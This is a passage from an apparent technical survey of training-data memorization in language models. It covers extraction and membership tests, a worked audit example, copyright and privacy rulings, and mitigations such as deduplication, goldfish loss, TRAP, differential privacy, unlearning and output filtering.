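At a thousand attempts per second, $3\times10^{21}$ attempts would take almost seven times the age of the universe. But a passage above its book's threshold is still evidence of memorization, because it is more predictable to the model than anything in a comparable new book. By this standard, memorized text made up 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage, or 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ. More than half of the book was memorized but impractical to extract word for word by sampling. Other decoding methods can extract some improbable passages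 with much less computation, so which passages are practical to extract depends on the method as well as the model.

These thresholds have no guaranteed false-positive rate because each is the highest score in one control book. If a model had trained on neither of two similar books, the highest-scoring passage would be equally likely to come from either. A single passage above the threshold is therefore weak evidence, and the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one. But this kind of chance result cannot explain coverage of 31% to 69%.

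A poor match between the books is a more serious concern, as it was for the Wikipedia entries, because the web contains years of discussion of *The Da Vinci Code* but not of the newer control books. But a much stricter test changes the results only moderately. At 100,000 times each book's threshold, coverage of the three books was still 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6%, in the same order as above.

### Membership tests and copy count

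Membership inference is an alternative when extraction fails, but its success also depends on the number of copies. Many earlier tests compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training cutoff, so a method could succeed by detecting dates. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem because their non-members were texts that the Hubble lottery had left out. The table shows how often the simplest test, which compares losses, scored a planted text above a left-out one for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens.

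| Copies | Passages from unpopular books | Biographies | Benchmark questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Guessing would score 0.50. A more elaborate method that uses only a text's least predictable tokens raised the score to 0.73 for benchmark questions with four copies, but its best score for texts with one copy was 0.58. Membership tests therefore work very well on the texts that are easiest to extract and poorly on texts that occur once.

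An auditor who suspects that a developer used a whole collection can pool many weak signals. If the losses in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a score of 0.54 means that the averages are about 0.14 standard deviations apart. With $m$ texts in each group, the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{2/m}$ standard deviations. A difference of three standard errors then requires

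$$m=2\left(\frac{3}{0.14}\right)^2\approx920$$

texts from the suspected collection and as many matched controls. This could show that the model trained on much of the collection, but it couldn't identify which texts.

### The effect of surrounding text

Auditors usually prompt a model with only the beginning of a text, but in use, that text often follows instructions or documents added by a search system. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, measured how this added context changes the results. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 49,000 passages from the web pages in the Pile. They counted a passage as exposed if the model gave its 32-token continuation a probability above about one in nine million, or 0.61 per token.

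The researchers tested each passage alone, after the most closely related document in a collection of about 68,000, and after the least related one. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with the most closely related document. The last two columns are calculated from the published totals and the overlap between the two sets of exposed passages.

| Prompt length | Exposed alone | Exposed after a related document | Suppressed | Released |
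|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 116 | 95 | 28 | 7 |
| 64 tokens | 384 | 387 | 23 | 26 |
| 128 tokens | 659 | 672 | 24 | 37 |

Testing the short prompts alone would have missed the seven passages that were exposed only when the prompt also contained the related document. One passage exposed in Llama was from John Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn". The probability of the next lines rose from about 1 in 1.7 billion to 1 in 6,700 when the prompt also contained a discussion of words for a lover of silence.

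Satvaty and colleagues conclude that context suppresses more passages than it exposes, but their figures for this model support that only for the shortest prompts. In all three models, the set of exposed passages changed less with longer prompts, and most changes involved passages already close to the threshold. An auditor can therefore save effort by retesting only the borderline passages with different surrounding text.

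The prompt's format had a larger effect. When the researchers presented the opening words as a user's message in a chat and measured the continuation as the assistant's reply, exposure fell sharply in every model. A test in chat format can seriously underestimate what a model has memorized.

The study had no controls from outside the training data, so some exposed passages may be predictable rather than memorized. In one published example, the continuation repeats several sentences from the prompt. The prompt could make this text more likely even if the model had not memorized it.

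### A worked audit

A developer who has the training data can use the predictors to choose a better sample of passages to test. Suppose the developer can test only 10,000 passages. A uniform sample gives every passage the same chance of selection. For a stratified sample, the developer first sorts the passages into groups, called strata, and then draws a chosen number from each.

The developer sorts passages by three properties:

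- Copy count, with near-duplicates counted as partial copies.
- Surprise, measured with a reference model that did not train on the passage.
- Training stage, meaning the half of the run in which the model last saw the passage. Passages with ten or more copies need no such split in a shuffled run, because the chance that all ten copies fall in the first half is only about one in a thousand.

The test is exact reproduction of 50 tokens. All figures in the table are invented.

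| Copies | Surprise | Last seen | Share of data | Tested in uniform sample | Tested in stratified sample | Extracted in stratified sample | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Ordinary | First half | 40% | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 0.040% |
| 1–9 | Ordinary | Second half | 45% | 4,500 | 3,000 | 6 | 0.090% |
| 1–9 | High | First half | 5% | 500 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.005% |
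| 1–9 | High | Second half | 5% | 500 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.005% |
| 10–99 | Ordinary | Any | 4% | 400 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.200% |
| 10–99 | High | Any | 0.5% | 50 | 500 | 20 | 0.020% |
| 100 or more | Any | Any | 0.5% | 50 | 500 | 250 | 0.250% |

The stratified sample yields 331 successes out of 10,000, or 3.31%. This is not the model's extraction rate, because the sample contains far too many much-copied passages. To correct for that, the developer multiplies the rate in each stratum by its share of the training data and adds up the results:

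$$\hat p=\sum_hW_h\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of the data in stratum $h$, $n_h$ the number of passages tested and $x_h$ the number extracted. The sum is 0.61%, less than a fifth of the unweighted figure. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_hW_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}=0.053\%,\qquad\hat p_h=\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

A uniform sample of 10,000 passages would also give about 0.61% on average, but with a standard error of 0.078%. It would need about 21,000 to be as precise.

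The stratified sample gives much more precise estimates for the smaller groups. A uniform sample would include about 50 surprising passages with 10 to 99 copies, of which about two would be extracted. The 95% confidence interval for the extraction rate would run from 0.5% to 14%. In the stratified sample, 20 of 500 such passages were extracted, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 6.1%.

Passages with fewer than ten copies contribute 0.14 percentage points, or 23% of the total. In a training set of a billion passages, that would be 1.4 million extractable passages. Testing only heavily duplicated text would miss all of these, although they are the ones most likely to include private information.

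The audit still can't show whether training stage matters. Among ordinary passages with few copies, it extracted three from the first half of training and six from the second, and chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly about half the time. To study such small effects, the developer should compare average log-probabilities, which change long before a passage becomes extractable.

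Each stratum also needs its own controls, since ordinary text is easier to guess than surprising text. Suppose the model reproduces 0.04% of new passages that resemble the training passages with few copies. The stratum with few copies makes up 95% of the data, so false positives would account for 0.038 of the 0.14 percentage points it contributes, more than a quarter. The developer should subtract each stratum's false-positive rate before applying the weights.

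### Testing without the training data

An outsider can't carry out this audit because it requires copy counts, the training order and each stratum's share of the data. Counting copies on the public web gives only a rough estimate of the number in the training data, since developers filter and deduplicate what they collect. Without a list of training texts, an outsider also can't sample from them to estimate an overall rate of memorization.

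An outsider can show that a model has memorized a particular text. With an open-weight model, the tester can calculate the text's probability and compare it with the probabilities of newer texts of the same kind. With a commercial model that returns only words, the tester needs long, nearly exact output as evidence, which Ahmed and colleagues obtained. They required 100-word passages, a much stricter test than the usual 50 tokens, so coincidence or general predictability is an implausible explanation. An outsider who knows the training order of one model can also test whether another model derives from it.

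A failed extraction is very weak evidence that a text was not in the training data. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a given passage, and that the model can reproduce 0.6% of its training passages and no others. After a failed attempt, the probability is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.994}{0.5\times0.994+0.5\times1}=49.8\%$$

so the auditor has learned almost nothing. The same problem arises with whole books. Llama 3.1 70B trained on all 200 books in the 2025 study, but for most of them coverage was below 2%.

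A failed extraction doesn't prove that the model has not memorized the text. The model may give the text a probability well above that of any control text but still too low for sampling to produce it, or it may need a longer prompt or different surrounding text. In a commercial system, a refusal or an output filter may also hide what the model would otherwise produce. An auditor can reasonably report that a stated number of attempts with stated prompts did not extract the text, which is a much narrower claim than saying the model has not memorized it.

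### Courts and regulators

Courts disagree about what memorization means for copyright. In the United States, judges in two 2025 cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the plaintiffs had not presented compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. Kadrey may have had little such evidence to find, because coverage of his book *Sandman Slim* was below 0.4% in every model tested. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2025 that differences in memorization between books make it harder for one lawsuit to represent all authors.

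GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, arguing that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple queries. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich largely ruled in GEMA's favour, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court found that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

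The court's evidence was essentially an extraction test. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' output and ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. A model could still match a text because the text is generally predictable, so researchers also test new texts. But predictability is unlikely to explain matches with long, distinctive lyrics.

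OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court had referred to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice was due to clarify the relevant law.

On 31 July 2026, the same Munich court ruled against Suno, which makes an AI music generator, in a case about six songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that relatively simple prompts had produced the songs, and that the court refused to apply the copyright exception for text and data mining. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a work imperfectly. This contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against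 Stability AI. PPC Land reports that the Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs as model parameters, but the law firm CMS notes that the judgment is not final.

In both Munich cases, the models produced the works in response to simple prompts. It is less clear how a court would treat a memorized passage that a model would need $10^{21}$ attempts to output. Cooper and colleagues note that such a passage could technically count as a copy even if nobody can retrieve it, though the practical risk would be small.

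Privacy regulators have to decide whether a model trained on personal data still contains it. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant given all the means reasonably likely to be used. Like a limit on the number of attempts, this standard depends on realistic effort. Developers who rely on it need tests that cover texts that appear only a few times in the training data, because personal details often occur only once or twice.

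## Attempts to control what a model retains

If copy count, training order and rarity determine what a model memorizes, changing one of them should change what the model retains. Developers have tried to control memorization at every stage, from preparing the training data to filtering the finished model's output. Most of the methods require more computation, reduce the model's general ability or prevent it from learning some facts.

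### Removing duplicates

The simplest method is to delete extra copies before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee and colleagues removed near-identical documents and long repeated passages, including a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in one web dataset. Models trained on the cleaned data produced memorized text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel reported in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once, so deleting nine of ten copies can reduce how often a model generates a sequence by far more than 90%.

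Near-duplicates limit what deduplication can achieve. In the sequences Shilov and colleagues studied, near-duplicates far outnumbered exact copies, so deleting all but one exact copy of each would lower the estimated effective number of copies by only 20% to 29%. A looser matching rule would catch more near-duplicates but also delete documents that merely share a template.

Deduplication also does nothing for text that appears only once, as many private details do, and it can remove useful repetition. Ghosal and colleagues trained models on web text plus a small number of children's stories. The models predicted new stories better when the training data repeated its children's stories than when it included each one only once.

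### Dilution and early placement

Wei and colleagues draw two recommendations from the Hubble models: dilute sensitive texts by enlarging the training set, and place them early in training.

Dilution weakened memorization in Hubble, but it is a limited safeguard. Even in the larger training set, texts with 64 copies were almost perfectly distinguishable from texts randomly left out of training. Training on five times as much data takes about five times as much computation, and a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records can't easily find five times as many records. Useful facts with a fixed number of copies also become diluted.

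The evidence for early placement comes only from models with 1 billion parameters. Larger models retain more of their training order, so they might forget early texts less completely. Early placement also protects only the final model, since Hubble checkpoints saved soon after training on the planted texts still showed strong memorization.

A developer has to identify sensitive texts before placing them early in training, and could usually delete them instead. Early placement makes most sense for texts the model should learn from but not recite, such as medical records. But the model may forget rare medical facts in the records along with the patients' names. Developers may also want their best material late in training. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whose developers switched to their highest-quality sources for the last 1.5 trillion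 of 15 trillion training tokens. If any of that material is sensitive, the model has little training left in which to forget it.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, kept the repeated texts but changed what the model learns from them. Their goldfish loss skips some tokens:

$$L=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_iG_i\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

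$G_i$ is 1 if the loss includes token $i$ and 0 if it skips that token, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens included. The training program chooses which tokens to skip.

1. For each position, it applies a hash function to the preceding $h$ tokens. The function always gives the same number for the same tokens, but the numbers look random.
2. If the number falls in the lowest $1/k$ of the range, the program leaves the token at that position out of the loss.
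3. It updates the model using the remaining tokens. The model still processes the skipped tokens as context for later ones.

To reproduce the passage, the model has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original. The hash ensures that the same tokens are skipped in every exact copy. If they were chosen at random for each copy, the copies together would train the model on every token.

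A model that gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999 reproduces a 256-token passage with probability $0.999^{256}$, or 77%. If every third token is not memorized and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.95, the probability of reproducing the passage drops to 1%. For a 16-token passage, it drops only from 98% to 75%.

Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss at $k=4$. They also trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including 50 copies each of 2,000 Wikipedia passages. With $k=3$ or $k=4$, the output overlapped with the passages about as much as the output of a model that had never trained on them. When the $k=4$ model departed from a passage, it did so at a skipped token 81% of the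 time.

Benchmark results barely changed, but the model learned less from each training token. At $k=4$, it takes 26.7 billion tokens to get 20 billion that count towards the loss.

The goldfish loss mainly prevents extraction. The models still gave the planted passages a higher probability, and a membership test that adjusted for how compressible each text was identified over 60% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Searching over 30 candidate continuations at once also recovered more text than greedy decoding when $k$ was larger than 3.

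#### Larger models and smaller gaps

Xu and colleagues, who planted the long book passages, later used the method on larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. They set $k=50$ and $h=50$, which skips only 2% of tokens. Even after 128 copies, the overlap between the output and the original stayed below 0.4, compared with more than 0.95 for most passages when the largest model was trained normally. The developers of *Apertus* adopted the same settings.

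Such small gaps interrupt the copying of long passages much better than short ones. If each token has a 2% chance of being skipped, a 500-token passage has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of containing no gap, while a 50-token passage has a 36% chance, and a phone number would usually contain none.

Near-duplicates are another weakness, as Hans and colleagues acknowledge. With $h=50$, changing one word gives the next 50 tokens a new set of gaps. The chance that both versions skip any given token is $0.02^2$, or 0.04%, so the model trains on almost the whole stretch across the two versions. A smaller $h$ makes the gaps more consistent but removes parts of common phrases. With $h=7$, a model might never learn that "Power" completes "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

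The method works less well on text a model has already memorized. *Democratizing AI* further trained models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia pages, skipping half of all tokens. Exact reproduction fell to about the level for pages left out of this training. It still rose slightly in the larger model, probably because the model had memorized the skipped tokens during pretraining.

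#### Filling in the middle

Rearranging the training text also changes what a tester can extract. In fill-in-the-middle training, a model learns to produce the middle of a passage from its beginning and end. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares this with ordinary left-to-right training, using repeated book excerpts. Extraction from the fill-in-the-middle model stayed low when an excerpt had few copies and rose more steadily as the number of copies grew. The ordinary model was more likely to reproduce long continuations. Fill-in-the-middle training repeatedly split excerpts at different points, which made more partial reconstructions possible. The two models performed almost equally on eight benchmark tasks.

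### Separate neurons for memorized text

Ghosal and colleagues designed Memorization Sinks, a four-step method that lets a model learn from repeated texts and then removes what is specific to each text.

1. The developer gives every training sequence an identifier, with the same identifier for all copies.
2. In each layer's main processing block, the developer reserves some neurons as sinks. In the basic experiment, they make up 30% of the neurons in the block.
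3. During training, a sequence activates all the shared neurons and a fixed selection of the sinks, determined by its identifier.
4. After training, the developer removes all the sinks.

The method relies on interference between texts. Training on other texts interferes less with a sequence's sinks than with the shared neurons, because most other texts activate different sinks. Details of the sequence therefore build up in its sinks, while patterns common to many texts build up in the shared neurons.

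Ghosal and colleagues tested this on 360-million-parameter models trained on 1 billion tokens and 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 2 billion. Removing the sinks closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models predicted new stories about as well as ordinarily trained models, so they kept the benefit of repetition that deduplication loses.

Closing half the gap between the loss on new stories and the loss on repeated ones prevents most verbatim copying but leaves considerable memorization. For example, suppose the loss is 2.0 on new stories and 0.01 on repeated ones. Raising the loss on repeated stories to 1.0 gives an average probability of 0.37 per token, so the chance of generating 50 tokens exactly is about $10^{-22}$. But 1.0 is still far below 2.0, and a membership test could easily detect the difference.

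The method also depends on recognizing copies. In a small experiment, it still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong identifier, but much less well at 50%. Consistent identifiers would be hard to assign in web data, which contains many near-duplicates. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested the method against determined extraction attempts.

### Penalizing details that other examples do not support

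TRAP, the method proposed by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, reduces memorization during fine-tuning without requiring anyone to label sensitive text. The developer splits the data in half, trains a reference model on one half and then trains the released model on the other. For each token, the released model minimizes

$$-\log p(x_t)+w\max\left(0,\log p(x_t)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t)-m\right)$$

where $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' probabilities given the preceding tokens, $w$ is the strength of the penalty and $m$ is the advantage allowed before the penalty applies.

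If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the released model gives it 0.4, the advantage is $\ln4$, or 1.39. When the advantage exceeds the allowed level, the penalty multiplies the usual update by $1-w$, so $w=0.5$ halves the update, $w=1$ stops it and $w=2$ reverses it. Otherwise, training proceeds as usual. The penalty therefore mainly affects details that occur in only one half of the data, such as a patient's identifier.

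The tests covered models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, using student essays, clinical cases and synthetic job applications. TRAP removed most of the measured memorization with little increase in the loss on new examples. Most other methods, including the goldfish loss, gave results close to ordinary training on both measures. Differential privacy reduced memorization nearly to the level of an untrained model, but the model lost most of what it had gained from fine-tuning. On the essays, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, also worked well, and combining it with TRAP gave the best results.

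The hardest test mixed ordinary job applications with a 1% minority whose answers were random favourite numbers. Under ordinary fine-tuning, a model with 160 million parameters memorized almost all of them. TRAP reduced memorization almost to the level of an untrained model and raised the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat. But the test had just 20 secret numbers, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. TRAP also has no formal guarantee, trains the released model on only half the data and has not been tested against an attacker who adapts to it.

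Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested simpler controls. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss on new examples reached its minimum early, but memorization kept rising until about ten times as many epochs had passed. Stopping training at the minimum prevented much of this memorization. Using more data or a lower learning rate also reduced it.

Early stopping was least effective at preventing memorization of rare details. Models memorized the favourite numbers more strongly when the numbers made up 1% of a mixed dataset than when they were the only training data. A model trained only on the numbers had nothing general to learn, so its loss on new examples stopped improving after one epoch. In the mixed dataset, the ordinary applications kept lowering that loss for several more epochs, so training continued and the model saw the numbers again in each epoch.

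### Increasing memorization deliberately

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, increased the pressure to memorize in order to study its effects. They describe their method as a research tool, not a privacy safeguard. It combines two losses:

$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{standard}}+\alpha L_{\text{sharp}}$$

To calculate $L_{\text{sharp}}$, the program divides the model's logits by a temperature of 0.1 before converting them to probabilities, which exaggerates the differences between the tokens' probabilities. Ordinary training corresponds to $\alpha=0$, so adjusting $\alpha$ can't reduce memorization below its usual level.

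When a model chooses between two tokens and the right one has a probability of 0.4, sharpening lowers that probability to 0.017 and makes the update to the token's logit about 16 times as strong as in ordinary training. If the right token has a probability of 0.6, sharpening raises it to 0.983 and makes the update weaker than usual. Sharpening therefore concentrates training on tokens that greedy decoding would get wrong. Zhang and Emami attribute the effect to strengthening predictions that are already confident, but this calculation does not support that explanation.

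Six models with 82 million to 27 billion parameters were trained on data that included 50 questions from each of five benchmarks. As $\alpha$ rose, accuracy on these questions increased in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on other questions hardly changed. Larger models generally responded more strongly.

The results on rarity are less clear. Zhang and Emami report that sequences of rare words were harder to memorize, citing the models' higher loss on them at every setting. But rare words are harder to predict even without memorization. Their loss also fell the most as $\alpha$ rose, from 36.8 to 29.7, compared with 32.4 to 27.2 for the most common words. Sequences of medium-frequency words had the lowest loss. They also treat a shrinking perplexity gap between new and training examples as a sign of stronger memorization. The usual interpretation is the opposite,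 because memorization lowers perplexity on training examples and widens the gap.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only method here with a mathematical guarantee. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one example. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $O$,

$$P(M(D)\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(M(D')\in O)+\delta$$

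A small $\varepsilon$ means that including an example can hardly change the probability of any result. This limit applies to anything someone could do with the model, so it limits both extraction and membership inference. The term $\delta$ allows the probability to exceed the limit by a small amount.

The standard method for training with differential privacy computes a separate gradient for each example and scales down any gradient above a fixed length, which limits how much any one example can change the parameters in an update. It then adds random noise to the combined gradient and updates the model.

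*VaultGemma* describes a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way from the start, with $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each 1,024-token sequence. Suppose one sequence contains a random ten-digit number. Someone guessing without access to the sequence has a 1 in 10 billion chance of getting it right. The guarantee limits the chance after training to

$$e^2\times10^{-10}+1.1\times10^{-10}\approx8.5\times10^{-10}$$

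or about 1 in 1.2 billion.

Repetition weakens this protection because the guarantee counts each copy as a separate example. For $c$ copies, it becomes

$$\left(c\varepsilon,\;c\,e^{(c-1)\varepsilon}\delta\right)$$

The developers sampled some documents up to seven times. With seven copies, the guaranteed limit for the ten-digit number rises to about 1 in 4,000, though the actual risk may be far lower.

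VaultGemma showed no exact or approximate memorization when its developers tested it on about a million training samples, using 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations. If the samples were independent, zero memorized samples in a million would put the true memorization rate below about 3 in a million at 95% confidence. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some memorization, including Gemma 2, whose data and training recipe VaultGemma shares.

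The benefit required a lot of computation. Each update used about 518,000 sequences to keep the noise from overwhelming what the model learned. The 100,000 updates used about 53 trillion tokens in total, counting repeated use of the same text. The table compares the resulting model with Gemma 3 1B and the much older GPT-2 XL, both trained without differential privacy. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), in which models wrote Wikipedia articles and another model checked their claims.

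| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims about AI topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims about science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma trailed Gemma 3 most on factual questions and least on social reasoning. Differential privacy may not explain the whole difference, because Gemma 3 also had newer data and a newer training recipe. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, even though all the articles were newer than GPT-2 XL's training data.

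Ramesh and colleagues also varied how often an invented fact occurred in the training data of a small GPT-2 model. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that occurred once in each of 15 epochs. At $\varepsilon=30$, a fact had to occur 60 times per epoch, or 900 times in total, for the model to learn it. At $\varepsilon=13$ or below, the model learned none of the facts, even at 60 occurrences per epoch. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, and much larger batches can make the noise that differential privacy adds less damaging. VaultGemma learned some facts at $\varepsilon=2$, so these counts do not apply to every private model.

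Private models also tended to give wrong answers in place of the missing facts. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, differential privacy spread its predictions over more tokens, including incorrect ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on new articles about AI raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%, but with private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon=8$ the share was 31.6%. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the knowledge GPT-J had gained in pretraining.

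### Removing texts after training

Unlearning methods try to remove particular texts from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Wei and colleagues tested three of them on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens. Two, Representation Misdirection and Representation Rerouting, disrupt the model's internal activations on the chosen texts. The third, SatImp, lowers the probability of tokens in those texts, giving some tokens more weight than others.

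The test used book passages and biographies with 256 copies each. Wei and colleagues used each method to try to remove half of these texts and keep the other half. An ideal result would match a model that had never trained on the removed texts, without affecting the kept ones. No method achieved this at any setting, though SatImp came closest. All three methods also weakened the model's memory of the kept texts and its performance on similar texts that it had never trained on.

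Ghosal and colleagues trained models to memorize either ordinary stories or strings of random tokens, then tried to find and remove the neurons responsible. Removing the stories damaged the models' general language ability more than removing the random strings did. They also proved that, in a simplified network, training stores a natural sequence using the same internal features that support general language. Memory of ordinary prose is therefore harder to remove without damaging that ability than memory of the random strings often used to test unlearning.

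Ghosal and colleagues tried to force memorized text into separate neurons by letting repeated texts update only one group of neurons and other texts only another. The model learned less from both kinds of text, and the two groups came to depend on each other, so removing the memorization group still damaged the model. Memorization Sinks therefore lets every text update the shared neurons.

Another approach, steering, changes the model's activations as it generates text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports that weak steering of Pythia 2.8B reduced exact reproduction, which was 53.5% without steering. But the share of outputs that were similar in meaning but not exact rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Part of this increase is automatic, because an exact copy with one word changed moves into the similar category. Even so, fewer exact copies do not necessarily mean that the model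 reproduces less of the content.

### Filtering the output

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and block any output that matches the training data. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues proposed checking output against a Bloom filter, a compact index for quickly testing whether a sequence is probably in a collection. They also warned against relying on such filters, because memorized text can pass an exact-match filter if a few words or the formatting change.

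A filter that blocks only exact 50-token matches would miss most near-copies, which are common enough to make this a serious weakness. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* found about 24 times as much approximate memorization as exact memorization, on average. It counted a 50-token continuation as approximate if it differed from the original by no more than 10%, or five edits.

A filter that blocks shorter matches, of eight tokens, would catch every continuation within five edits of the original. Five edits leave at least 45 of the original tokens, split into at most six runs, so at least one run has eight or more tokens. But this filter would also block many ordinary phrases, and it would still miss a thorough paraphrase. Filtering does not change the model's parameters, so anyone who can run the model without the filter can extract the text as before.

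### The cost to useful rare knowledge

If the long-tail argument is right, preventing a model from memorizing rare examples will make it less accurate on similar new cases. The table gives the likely effect of each method on a useful fact that occurs in only one document.

| Method | Likely effect on the fact | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | None, since the single copy remains | No direct test |
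| Dilution | Weaker memory | Planted texts and benchmark questions in Hubble |
| Early placement | Forgotten by the end of training | Planted texts in small Hubble models |
| Goldfish loss | Not learned if the loss skips a key token | General benchmarks only |
| Memorization Sinks | May disappear with the removed neurons | Loss on new stories only |
| TRAP | Penalized in the same way as a private detail | Average loss on new examples only |
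| Differential privacy | Very hard to learn | Large losses on factual tests |
| Unlearning | At risk if it resembles a removed text | Damage to similar planted texts |
| Output filter | Retained, and the model can state it in other words | No direct test |

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one document. If a model trained without the document would answer a question correctly 1% of the time, then at $\varepsilon=2$ training on the document can raise that to at most about 7.4%. With two documents the limit is about 55%, and with three there is effectively no limit. VaultGemma's low score on factual questions suggests that, in practice, a fact must appear in far more than three documents for the model to learn it.

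Average scores for the goldfish loss and TRAP could hide a loss of rare knowledge. Hans and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia passages improved one question-answering benchmark as much under the goldfish loss as under ordinary training. But the training data contained 50 copies of each passage, so the result is weak evidence about facts that occur once. TRAP's small increase in average loss is also weak evidence, because forgetting a single fact affects the loss on only a few tokens.

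A minor poet's birthplace and a private person's address can appear equally often in the training data and be equally hard to predict. No method based only on frequency and predictability can keep one and remove the other. A direct test would add both kinds of detail to the training data the same number of times, then check whether the model can answer new questions about the poets without revealing the addresses.
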